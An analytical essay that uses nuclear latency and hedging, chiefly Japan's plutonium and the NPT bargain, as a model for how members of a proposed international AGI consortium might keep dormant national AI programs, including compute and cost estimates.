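# Nuclear latency and hedging as a model for dormant national AI programs

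## Threshold nuclear states and the idea of an exclusive AGI consortium

Nuclear latency is the condition of a state that has the technology to make nuclear weapons but has not made them. Analysts call such a state a threshold state if it could build them fairly quickly, and their usual example is Japan. Several writers on artificial intelligence want governments to assign the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all the work people do, to one international consortium. Members would agree that only the consortium may build the most advanced systems. Like a threshold state, a member could still maintain a dormant national AI program, keeping engineers, data centers and know-how ready for frontier work without doing it.

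No AGI consortium exists, and the proposed designs for one differ a good deal. We can therefore only infer how members would behave, and the nuclear record is the obvious basis for doing so.

### Why the same plants serve reactors and bombs

Reactors and bombs both run on fissile material. When a slow neutron hits an atom of this material, the atom splits and releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. A reactor releases the energy from this chain reaction slowly, while a bomb releases it all at once. Getting enough uranium-235 or plutonium, the two fissile materials that matter in practice, is the biggest technical hurdle to building a weapon, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear 101*.

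Natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, typically by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors use low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20 percent uranium-235. The same technology can produce the highly enriched uranium that weapons need.

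Plutonium, by contrast, forms inside a reactor when neutrons strike the uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the rest of the spent fuel, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. The separated plutonium can go into new reactor fuel or nuclear weapons.

A country that only wants electricity doesn't need its own enrichment or reprocessing plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks in Nuclear Energy Programs* (2018) argues that the world has more enrichment capacity than its reactors require, that building an enrichment plant costs billions of dollars, and that burying spent fuel is cheaper than reprocessing it. But a government may still have a good reason to build an enrichment plant. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that Russia has more than 40 percent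 of global enrichment capacity and that, since its invasion of Ukraine, some countries have been considering their own plants in case their supply is cut. The global surplus does little to reassure a country that distrusts Russia. From outside, though, a plant meant to secure fuel looks much like one meant to help build a bomb.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments signed the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* in 1968 and extended it indefinitely in 1995. The treaty, whose text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes, divides its parties into two classes. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States count as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III also requires these states to accept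 safeguards, which are the declarations, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in civil use.

In exchange for forgoing nuclear weapons, the non-nuclear-weapon states keep an "inalienable right" under Article IV to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with access to equipment and scientific information. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, and all parties agree in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

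The treaty bans weapons but not enrichment or reprocessing, and as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, it makes no part of the fuel cycle illegal. A state can therefore complete the hardest step toward a bomb under inspection and in full compliance. Article X also lets any party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must say what those events are, but it decides for itself whether they meet that standard.

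This bargain is under strain, though the treaty remains in force. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, recalls that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue. Six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found the parties split over all three elements of the bargain (disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses).

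### A capacity and a policy

Latency describes what a state can do. In *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, Joseph Pilat of Los Alamos National Laboratory defines it broadly as having many or all of the technologies, facilities, materials, expertise and resources that weapons require, short of full weaponization. The expertise includes tacit knowledge, meaning people's unwritten skills and know-how. Researchers who count latent states need something easier to observe. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of how latency affects cooperation with the United States, uses the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium as its criterion.

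By that test, latency is common. *Atomic Ambiguity* counts 31 states that have been latent at some point, based on the dataset in Fuhrmann and Tkach's *Almost nuclear* (2015), which covers 1939 to 2012. It compares these with the 13 that have ever had nuclear weapons. The groups overlap, since a state that makes its own bomb material passes through latency on the way, but the gap is still wide.

Hedging means that a government deliberately keeps the option of a forbidden or forgone capability open without exercising it. Levite, in an article on why states give up or hold back their nuclear programs, introduced nuclear hedging to explain behavior that others had read as plain renunciation or as slow progress toward a bomb. A state can be latent without hedging, because the centrifuges it wanted for reactor fuel can also enrich uranium for weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation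 says that no step in the fuel cycle by itself signals an intent to build weapons. Inspectors can measure uranium and count centrifuges, but evidence of whether a cabinet means to keep the option open is found in minutes, budgets and conversations, and that intent may change with the next election.

The term "latency" has been used outside the nuclear field for some time. Davis (2011), writing at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, used "strategic latency" in *Strategic Latency and World Order* for a condition in which technologies that could bring military or economic advantage remain untapped. Davis was struck by how much restraint states had shown. Nine states had nuclear arsenals when the article appeared, and South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up weapons they once held. Sweden, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil had come close to acquiring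 them but pulled back. Davis argued that access to the technology could not explain this pattern, because many states could also make chemical and biological weapons but few did. Latent capacity tends to stay dormant until political forces combine to produce an intention to use it.

Livermore's Strategic Latency Project then extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons. *Strategic Latency* (Davis and Nacht, 2018) has chapters on AI, neuroscience and 3D printing, and the term's meaning loosened as its scope grew. *Technology Innovation Is Great, But Strategy Is Better* (Blanken and Davis) applies it to the potential of emerging commercial technologies to disrupt international security. In that sense, latency is a property of a technology, regardless of who has it. A dormant national AI program is closer to the older, nuclear sense, in which a particular state has a capacity it has not yet used.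 A later proposal for Europe uses "AI latency" in much this older sense.

Pilat, who contributed a chapter to the same volume, did not think the comparison with AI worked. As Davis and Nacht summarize it, few if any current technologies can match the nuclear revolution, and AI would not qualify as a true strategic weapon. This was a claim about AI as it was in 2018. The people who design AGI consortiums assume that AI could confer an advantage on the nuclear scale. If it never could, there would be little reason to give one body a monopoly over it or to keep a reserve in case the monopoly failed.

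### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose the strictest design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on such work everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, restates the plan as one AGI project for the world, with a cap on computing power to keep the project from being drawn into a race.

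A moratorium needs a threshold between ordinary and advanced AI, and these proposals set it in FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on the kind of numbers that make up AI models. The total number of steps used to train a model is a rough measure of how powerful it will be. (This total is different from FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.) Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP for any training run outside MAGIC. Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts use as a standard unit of computing power, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number formats common in training. A hundred H100s running at full speed would reach the limit in about four months.

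The proposal would regulate compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity behind AI, because compute is physical and hard to hide, unlike algorithms and data. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, which weakens any fixed limit, so the proposal would lower the limit over time.

Inside MAGIC, researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. They would move on to stronger systems only if that succeeded. The site would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would sign agreements not to work on similar projects after they left. Every signatory would share in the benefits, including medical discoveries and eventual economic gains, but few would see the research. Results would be vetted before anyone outside, including researchers from member countries,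 could have them.

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether any of this is politically feasible. The moratorium would stop large training runs, and members would cut off the supply of AI chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Specialized AI for uses such as medical imaging or fraud detection would continue everywhere. A compliant member would therefore still have a national reserve of chips and people who know how to train models on them. The promise not to work on similar projects would bind only those who had been inside MAGIC.

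### Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat was an international organization that governments founded to establish and own a global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model for AGI than the usual precedents, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because the main uses of AGI are likely to be commercial. The research group followed up in January 2026 with *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which includes a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Its author describes the note as closer to work in progress than the group's usual publications and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

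The consortium has nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are the English-speaking intelligence partners. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are included because the semiconductor supply chain depends on them. Taiwan is not a founder, in the hope that this makes it easier for China to join later. The United States holds 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent goes to all countries "in good standing", which requires them not to train frontier models without permission or attack members. Other states and companies can buy the remaining 23 percent.

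Votes are allocated by equity, except that companies get none. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or enforcing the treaty, need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, so the other members could block the United States on these decisions but not overrule it. Forethought evidently sees the danger and adds physical checks. Half of the project's data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The founders would also hold, in encrypted pieces, the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it.

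The draft treaty's monopoly is looser than MAGIC's. A member may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research. That threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. A hundred thousand H100s would take about four months to reach it at full speed, and considerably longer in practice because chips rarely run at their peak.

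The arrangement is also temporary. Definitive terms would have to replace it within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. Governments would join knowing that the rules, and perhaps their shares, would be renegotiated at about the time AGI began to matter most. Some would probably want AI programs of their own to strengthen their bargaining position.

They would have the means, since one benefit of membership in the draft is the right to buy frontier chips. This looks a lot like Article IV of the NPT, under which states that give up the weapon receive help with closely related technology. The kill switches would not cover those chips, because the switches are for the project's own data centers. Forethought also lists a possible rival program by other democracies, an "Airbus for AGI", among the threats that could bring the United States to sign. It does not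 discuss what would happen to such a program after the signing.

### Who has the compute now

Both designs would start from a very unequal distribution of compute. The latest estimates, from October 2026, are in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including chips China makes for itself), and about 18 percent in all other countries.

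The distribution of compute by owner differs somewhat from its distribution by location. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by then, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in the country. That uncertainty matters for any proposal to count chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world total. They own some of the data centers in other countries, so a state may not be able to use the compute on its territory.

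A small share of the world's compute can still be a large amount. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, having grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. The hundred thousand chips in the example above are less than 1 percent of that. A middle-sized country with a percent or two of the world's compute could not keep pace with the leading American companies, but it could do a training run of the size that Intelsat for AGI would forbid. New chips would be harder to get, because a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of them.

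Three of the proposed founders, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, have the means to make fissile material, as an article in the online security magazine War on the Rocks observes, but none of them has built a bomb. If they joined an AGI consortium, they and the other members might also keep national AI programs in reserve. Those reserves could hold the consortium together, because no member would be helpless if another cheated, or they could break it up, because any member that left could fall back on its own program.

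## How Japan stays short of the bomb, and why states hedge

Some members of an AGI consortium would regard their engineers and data centers as a reserve for a national program, while others might never think of them that way. Scholars of nuclear weapons have argued over this distinction for decades, mostly about Japan, which has more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium but has not built a bomb.

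### Three kinds of hedging

*Never Say Never Again* (Levite, 2002) introduced the concept of nuclear hedging. It describes a state keeping the option to build nuclear weapons with its own technology within several weeks to a few years. Appearing to keep the option also counts, so hedging depends partly on what other governments believe. Levite wanted to explain why the 1960s forecasts of dozens of nuclear-armed states had not come true. Levite mainly credited the United States with creating a political climate that encouraged governments to hold back, but thought that some of them might still resume weapons work if circumstances changed.

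Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, shifted the question from why states want the bomb to how they pursue it. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), Narang distinguished hedgers from states that sprint for a weapon, hide their program or build under a great power's protection. Narang's later book *Seeking the Bomb*, which Shaw (2022) reviews in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, uses a state's circumstances to predict what kind of hedger it will be.

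A state that faces no acute threat will be a technical hedger. It develops the relevant technology and leaves the option open without saying so, a stance Narang sums up as "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". A state that faces an acute threat but has a great power's formal promise to defend it becomes an insurance hedger. It lets its protector know that it will build weapons if the protection fails, and it works to shorten the time it would need. If a threatened state has no such promise, the outcome depends on domestic politics. The state starts to pursue a bomb if there is a consensus for one; otherwise it is a hard hedger, which stands at the threshold and lacks only that consensus.

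By this logic, a new threat ends technical hedging, and an ally that looks unreliable can turn an insurance hedger into a hard hedger. A firmer promise from the ally should reverse that shift.

In *How Nations Go Nuclear*, a 2018 interview with Narang, Shellenberger also lists outward signs that distinguish the types. A technical hedger has civil nuclear power but does no weapons work, and only its political fringe talks about weapons. An insurance hedger could make bomb material, has done limited work on the weapon itself and discusses the subject occasionally. A hard hedger has weapons work under way, and its mainstream parties debate the bomb. Narang put Egypt and Bangladesh among the technical hedgers and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the insurance hedgers.

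Shaw objects that Narang studied only states that had explored getting the bomb. The theory therefore can't account for the many countries that invested heavily in nuclear technology and never seriously considered a weapon.

### Japan decides against a bomb

Yasuhiro Nakasone, later prime minister, saw the mushroom cloud over Hiroshima from the island of Shikoku while serving in the navy in 1945. By 1954 his party held the balance of power in the Diet, Japan's parliament, and used it to win the first substantial funding for nuclear development. Hymans (2011), in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation*, argues that Nakasone wanted both the technology and the chain of command that would let a future prime minister order a quick move to weapons. The Atomic Energy Basic Law of 1955 nonetheless limited nuclear work to peaceful purposes, which Hymans considers a concession to a public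 that hated the bomb.

Other leaders preserved the legal option to have nuclear weapons. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had the government's legal office declare that the constitution allowed nuclear weapons for self-defense, according to *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (Samuels and Schoff, 2013). Two years later, the Foreign Ministry warned against ruling them out.

China tested its first bomb in 1964. Eisaku Sato, Japan's prime minister for the rest of the decade, at first favored a Japanese bomb. In 1965 he asked the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, for a pledge to use nuclear weapons against China if war came, and both McNamara and President Johnson gave it. Japanese officials secretly studied the alternatives, including in a 1968–1970 report, and concluded that Japan was better off relying on the United States. In 1967 Sato had announced the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, which state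 that Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. He privately called the principles "nonsense", but they helped win him the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974.

Two policy papers from these years are the best evidence that someone in government meant to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. A 1969 Foreign Ministry study said that Japan would "keep the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons" whether or not it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would let nobody interfere with this. In 1971 Takuya Kubo, a senior defense official, wrote that nuclear weapons were of little use to Japan because such a small and crowded country would always lose more than it gained in a nuclear exchange. He still wanted Japan to be able to develop a considerable nuclear force at any time, less to influence China or the Soviet Union than to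 make the United States worry about proliferation and want to keep protecting Japan.

Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but took six more years to ratify it. Conservative politicians resented the treaty as discrimination by the great powers. Samuels and Schoff add that before ratifying, Japan obtained much greater latitude from the United States to handle and reprocess nuclear fuel. Japan therefore still had a way to obtain plutonium when it joined.

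### The plutonium and the plant at Rokkasho

Japan's first commercial power reactor was a British design, Calder Hall, which Britain was using at home to make plutonium for bombs. That interested Nakasone, but the reactor worked badly, and the electricity companies insisted on American light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons material. The companies also wanted to own their spent fuel. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, which sets nuclear policy, tried to keep it in state hands, but the companies and the Ministry of Finance objected, and the commission legalized private ownership in 1968. In the mid-1970s the companies hired British and French plants to reprocess their spent fuel.

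Japan planned to use the plutonium in fast breeder reactors, which produce more fissile material than they consume and could have freed the country from imported fuel. The plan failed because of engineering problems and cost. Monju, the prototype breeder, ran only for short periods in 1995 and 2010, and the government decided to scrap it in 2016. The companies had postponed the opening of their joint reprocessing plant in the northern village of Rokkasho 18 times by 2011, and it was still unfinished in September 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

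Japan reported to the IAEA that it had 44.3 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2011, with 9.3 tonnes in Japan and 35 tonnes in France and Britain. The total has hardly changed since. WION's *China Sounds Nuclear Alarm Over Japan's 44-Tonne Plutonium Stockpile* (2026), a news video from August, puts it at 44 tonnes. Only the plutonium in Japan would be available in a crisis, but the physicist Frank von Hippel said in 2013 that this amount was enough for a thousand weapons.

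Plutonium alone is not a weapon. Samuels and Schoff find Japanese researchers strong in several fields that bomb designers need, such as the physics of metals under shock and the shaping of explosives. Japan also has solid-fuel rockets. But it lacks experience in designing warheads and apparently in working plutonium metal, and its scientists have little to do with its defense planners. (Estimates of how long Japan would need run from under six months to more than ten years, partly because some analysts mean a single bomb and others a whole arsenal.)

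### The American guarantee

Japan relies on extended deterrence, the American promise to answer an attack on an ally with nuclear weapons if necessary. In the 1960s the promise was easy to see because the United States had nearly 3,000 nuclear weapons on land in Asia and the Pacific, about 1,200 of them in Okinawa. It withdrew the last of these from Asia in 1991.

Since then Japanese leaders have asked for reassurance more often. According to Samuels and Schoff, whenever the region becomes more dangerous or the American arsenal shrinks, somebody prominent in Tokyo mentions that Japan could build its own weapons, and Washington repeats its promise. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, Foreign Minister Taro Aso raised the subject, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice went to Tokyo to confirm that the United States would meet the "full range" of its commitments. President Obama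 gave similar assurances after the tests of 2009 and 2013.

Narang considers Japan the clearest case of insurance hedging. In the interview with Shellenberger, he explains Japan's fear of abandonment with the example of France, which built its own bomb because Charles de Gaulle doubted that the Americans would risk Pittsburgh to save Paris. That fear is hard to allay. Samuels and Schoff note that while North Korea's missiles could reach only Japan, people in Tokyo worried that Washington would not take the missiles seriously enough. As it became more likely that the missiles could reach America, they worried that Washington would be too frightened to act.

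Narang reports that Japan has told the Americans it would go nuclear without their guarantee. That does not follow from Narang's own scheme, in which a state that loses its protector builds weapons only if there is a domestic consensus for them, and otherwise becomes a hard hedger. *Why Japan will not go nuclear (yet)* (Hughes, 2007) found negligible support in Japan for an independent deterrent. Losing the guarantee might well change that, but nobody can be sure until it happens. The uncertainty is useful to a government that wants Washington to worry.

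### The debate over the three principles

In December 2025 an official who advises Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on security caused an uproar by personally endorsing nuclear weapons for Japan. The government's plans are much narrower. As Takahashi (2026) explains in *Takaichi, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, and a Strained US Nuclear Umbrella*, the immediate question is whether to allow American nuclear-capable forces on Japanese soil. That question concerns the third non-nuclear principle, which bans bringing nuclear weapons into Japan, and not the bans on having or making them.

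The third principle was never absolute. For decades, according to Samuels and Schoff, the government ignored the possibility that visiting American ships and aircraft were carrying nuclear weapons. In 2010 Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada told a parliamentary committee that if Japan's security ever depended on letting a nuclear-armed American ship call at a port, the government of the day would have to decide whether to allow it and then explain its decision to the public.

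The question has become more pressing because the United States is developing a nuclear-armed cruise missile for its submarines, which it expects to deploy after 2032. The submarines could call at Yokosuka, the American naval base near Tokyo. In June 2026 the Japan Innovation Party, the junior partner in the governing coalition, called for a "realistic review" of the third principle. The idea did not come only from the party. Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026) relays a report in the Mainichi newspaper that the prime minister's office had urged it on, because Takaichi's own Liberal Democrats could not bring themselves to say such things. (Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and China has an interest in the story, but its reports on the subject mostly repeat Japanese newspapers.)

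Takaichi has been cautious in public about Japan's three non-nuclear principles. In 2022, as a cabinet minister, she objected to a sentence in the National Security Strategy that committed Japan to them. At the Hiroshima and Nagasaki commemorations in August 2026, she said Japan "maintains" the principles but would not promise to repeat the sentence in the next strategy. In October she told parliament the wording was still open to discussion, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

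By November the government was leaning toward keeping all three non-nuclear principles and adding an exception that would let nuclear weapons in during an emergency. Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026) reports that a senior official argued for this openly on November 10, the day the coalition parties began working-level talks. Two weeks later the Asahi newspaper reported that the government might also drop the principles from the preamble to its arms export rules. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) reports that this raised doubts even within the ruling party. The government plans to finish the new strategy by the end of the year.

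Most voters want to keep Japan's non-nuclear principles. In an April Asahi poll cited in *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says* (Johnson, 2026), 75 percent wanted to keep them and 21 percent wanted to revise them. An August poll by another organization found 76 percent for keeping them, according to CGTN's *We Talk* (2026).

An emergency exception would break with official policy but would hardly be a step toward a Japanese bomb. The Japan Innovation Party says the exception is meant to make American deterrence more effective. In Narang's terms, Japan is an insurance hedger trying to strengthen its insurance, and if it succeeds, it will have less reason to build its own weapons.

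### Whether Japan hedges on purpose

Samuels and Schoff think Japan hedges deliberately. Besides the 1969 and 1971 papers, they cite what ministers said after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when the nuclear industry seemed likely to close. Satoshi Morimoto, the defense minister in 2012, described nuclear power as the basis of a "latent deterrent". Shigeru Ishiba, a former defense minister, wanted to keep the commercial reactors because they would let Japan make a warhead quickly. The government has also supported a fuel cycle that the United States and others gave up long ago as too expensive and dangerous.

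Hymans attributes the same fuel cycle to inertia. Changing Japan's nuclear policy requires the agreement of "veto players", whose number has grown in every period since the 1950s. By 2011 they included the prime minister, the economy ministry, the Atomic Energy Commission, the electricity companies, the reactor manufacturers and the governors of the prefectures with nuclear plants. The governors will not accept permanent stores of nuclear waste. As long as reprocessing remains the official plan, spent fuel does not count as waste, and the companies can keep it at "temporary" sites. If they gave up on reprocessing at Rokkasho, they would have waste and nowhere to put it, and might have to shut down their reactors. On this account, Japan keeps separating plutonium because it has never resolved the local politics of storing nuclear waste.

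The ownership of the plutonium fits this account. By Hymans's breakdown, the state owned only about 2 tonnes of the plutonium inside Japan at the end of 2009, and even that belonged to an agency whose nine directors included three from the electricity companies and only one from the economy ministry. I would not put much weight on property rights in an emergency, when the Diet could pass a law to seize the material. But it would have to do so in public, and Hymans's main conclusion is that Japan could not move to weapons quickly or secretly.

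Both sides cite testimony from Hiromi Arisawa, who served on the Atomic Energy Commission for 17 years. He recalled in 1972 that people had repeatedly pressed its members to permit basic research on making a bomb. Samuels and Schoff quote this as a sign of interest in weapons. Hymans also quotes the next part, in which Arisawa says he always refused. The full testimony shows that some people wanted a hedge but that others were able to stop it.

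We can tell the two readings apart by looking at decisions where good energy policy and a good hedge would have required different choices. Japan has made several, and most support Hymans's reading. The government let private companies own the plutonium and leave most of it in Europe, which a government intent on a weapons option would not have done. In the late 1970s the trade ministry proposed a Canadian reactor that was much better at producing plutonium, and the companies easily defeated the proposal. In 2006 the government ended its M-V solid-fuel rocket to save money, over the objections of politicians who saw its military value, although a smaller successor followed. After the Fukushima accident, Prime Minister Naoto Kan called in July 2011 for Japan to abandon nuclear power altogether, and the other veto players blocked the idea within hours. A deliberate hedge could also explain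 that, but inertia explains both why Japan hasn't built a bomb and why it hasn't closed its plants.

Better evidence would come from cabinet and budget papers. In 2005 the government set up a 12.7 trillion yen fund to cover Rokkasho's costs. If the papers behind that decision mention a weapons option, Samuels and Schoff are right about Japan's policy as well as its rhetoric. Spending on skills with no civil use, such as warhead design, would also support their view, as would a decision to keep reprocessing after Japan had found somewhere to put its waste.

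I think Hymans is right about why the plants exist, and Samuels and Schoff are right about what politicians do with them. Kubo could make the Americans worry without building anything, because the fuel cycle was already under way for the electricity companies' reasons and Japan only had to avoid denying what it could be used for. The current debate fits both explanations. Takaichi may be able to change the wording of a strategy document this year, because utilities and governors have no veto over that, but she would face all their vetoes if she tried to move the plutonium.

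### South Korea

South Korea is also a US ally, but unlike Japan it has no enrichment or reprocessing plants, despite its large nuclear industry. The United States forced it to drop a weapons program in the 1970s, and the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement gives Washington a say over any enrichment or reprocessing. But in 2004, according to Samuels and Schoff, South Korean officials admitted to the IAEA that government researchers had used lasers without authorization in 2000 to enrich a little uranium almost to weapons grade.

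South Koreans are far more supportive of acquiring nuclear weapons than the Japanese are. In 2025 the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, found that about three quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Roughly the same share of Japanese want to keep their country's non-nuclear principles. South Korean politicians have learned to use the public's support for the bomb. President Yoon Suk-yeol suggested in January 2023 that South Korea might build one if the threat from the North grew, and that April the United States agreed to consult South Korea regularly on nuclear planning.

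Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, has asked for technology instead. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, and approved the country's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. Both governments describe the fuel plants as peaceful, but they would also bring South Korea much closer to a bomb, which most South Koreans tell pollsters they want.

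South Korea remains an insurance hedger in Narang's scheme because the American guarantee still stands. Polls may also overstate South Korean support for a bomb, since respondents can favor one without facing the sanctions a real program would bring. Even so, South Korea is probably more tempted by nuclear weapons than Japan, although anyone judging by equipment alone would guess the opposite.

### Hedging inside a consortium

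The same types could appear in an AGI consortium, though this is an inference from the nuclear record. The threat would be that a rival, inside or outside the consortium, might gain a decisive lead in AI. The guarantee would be the consortium's promise to share its models and their benefits.

A member that feared no rival would be a technical hedger at most. It would pay for universities, data centers and an AI industry for the usual economic reasons, and perhaps a few officials would notice that these could later support a frontier program. Many members would not even be technical hedgers, much like the countries Narang left out, which have nuclear technology but have never considered using it to build weapons.

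An insurance hedger would feel threatened but rely on the consortium. It would keep a team and some computing power, and tell the other members that it would start its own program if they cut off its access. Like Kubo, it would aim this message mainly at its protector, which would be the United States under Forethought's draft treaty.

A hard hedger would no longer believe the promise. It might plan a training run above the legal limit, assign the staff, rehearse on smaller models, and wait only for a domestic political majority. Its data centers could still look the same as those of a member with no such plan. The Japanese dispute suggests looking for spending that makes no commercial sense. A government that pays to keep thousands of advanced chips idle while companies are queuing for them should have to explain why.

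Whether a national AI program stayed dormant would also depend on who could block a restart. Japan's electricity companies had no use for a bomb, and its reactor makers would have risked their exports by helping to build one. Frontier models, however, are what AI companies would most like to build and sell. If a government wanted to restart its program, its own companies would probably push it to hurry.

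## What a dormant national AI program would keep ready

The companies that would urge a government to restart its AI program already own much of what a restart would require. To build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), a state needs chips and data centers, power, researchers and engineers, training know-how, data, the weights of earlier models, and access to the factories that make chips. How much of each it should keep depends on what the reserve is for. Two proposals from 2026, both written for countries that fear losing access to American AI, reach nearly opposite conclusions.

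### A "good enough" model for Europe

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) want Europe to be able to build a "good enough" AI model quickly in a crisis. They call this capacity "AI latency" and cite Japan's nuclear industry as the clearest example of the principle. They argue that Europe cannot afford to compete with the American and Chinese leaders, but that if it only adopts foreign AI, it will have nothing to fall back on when a supplier cuts it off.

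They doubt that all of Europe would agree in time, so they would begin with a coalition of willing countries. Each would need a lab or company of its own that can build and adapt models, such as Mistral in France. The strategy then has five elements:

1. A permanent program would practice adapting open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Its staff would fine-tune them (train them further on narrower material) and distill them (train a smaller model on a stronger one's answers). Singapore already adapts such models in its SEA-LION program, which builds on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.
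2. The partners would invest in good datasets and in enough shared compute to do serious training on their own soil.
3. They would develop people for every stage of the work, from preparing data to deployment and safety.
4. Governments would buy some open-source AI and regularly practice switching from one supplier's model to another's.
5. The partners would agree in advance on what activates the reserve.

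Ward-Jackson and McBride expect paralysis if Europe has not agreed before a crisis on what would trigger a response. They suggest sudden export restrictions, diverging regulation, and a loss of access to models in critical sectors as possible triggers. They want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all. But Article 5 lets each ally decide how to respond, so a close copy might not prevent the paralysis. A month after they wrote, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for all users, which would have been a good test of any trigger.

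An agreed trigger departs from the Japanese model. Takuya Kubo, the defense official who wanted Japan to be able to build a nuclear force at any time, hoped to keep Washington uncertain about what Japan would do. If the trigger were published, Washington would know what to avoid. That may deter better, but the coalition would have to act when the trigger was met or lose credibility.

AI latency protects a country against losing a foreign supplier. A member of an AGI consortium would also face the risk that the treaty monopoly fails because another member cheats or leaves, which the proposal does not cover. If an American company cut off a European hospital, a model somewhat behind the frontier would probably restore most of the service, but it would be much less useful against a rival that was racing toward AGI and pulling further ahead.

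The proposal also assumes that others will keep publishing good open-weight models. If a treaty stopped everyone outside the consortium from training stronger ones, open models would stop improving near the treaty's limit, while the consortium's models kept improving in private. A European lab could still adapt the open models it had, but they would fall further behind the consortium's each year.

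### The price of reaching the frontier

A reserve that could match the frontier would be far more expensive. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a coalition of middle powers would have to spend about $500 billion over four years to build its own frontier developer. The project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five or six large nuclear reactors.

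The items would cost between $486 billion and $511 billion in total. More than half of the money would be spent on chips and data centers. Another $80 billion would go to electricity subsidies and local payments, which Leicht admits are effectively bribes, to keep the support of voters and host regions.

Leicht warns that the numbers could be off by a lot and claims only the right order of magnitude. At least one of them, the $3 billion for four years of electricity, looks low. At $50 a megawatt-hour, running 5 gigawatts all year would cost about $2.2 billion, so $3 billion would be enough only if most of the data centers open late or the coalition finds very cheap power. A higher figure would hardly change the total, though, because chips cost so much more.

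This is the cost of an active program, and a dormant one could delay some of the spending. It wouldn't have to pay researchers tens of millions of dollars each until it called them in. Spending on chips and data centers would be harder to delay because they take years to order and build.

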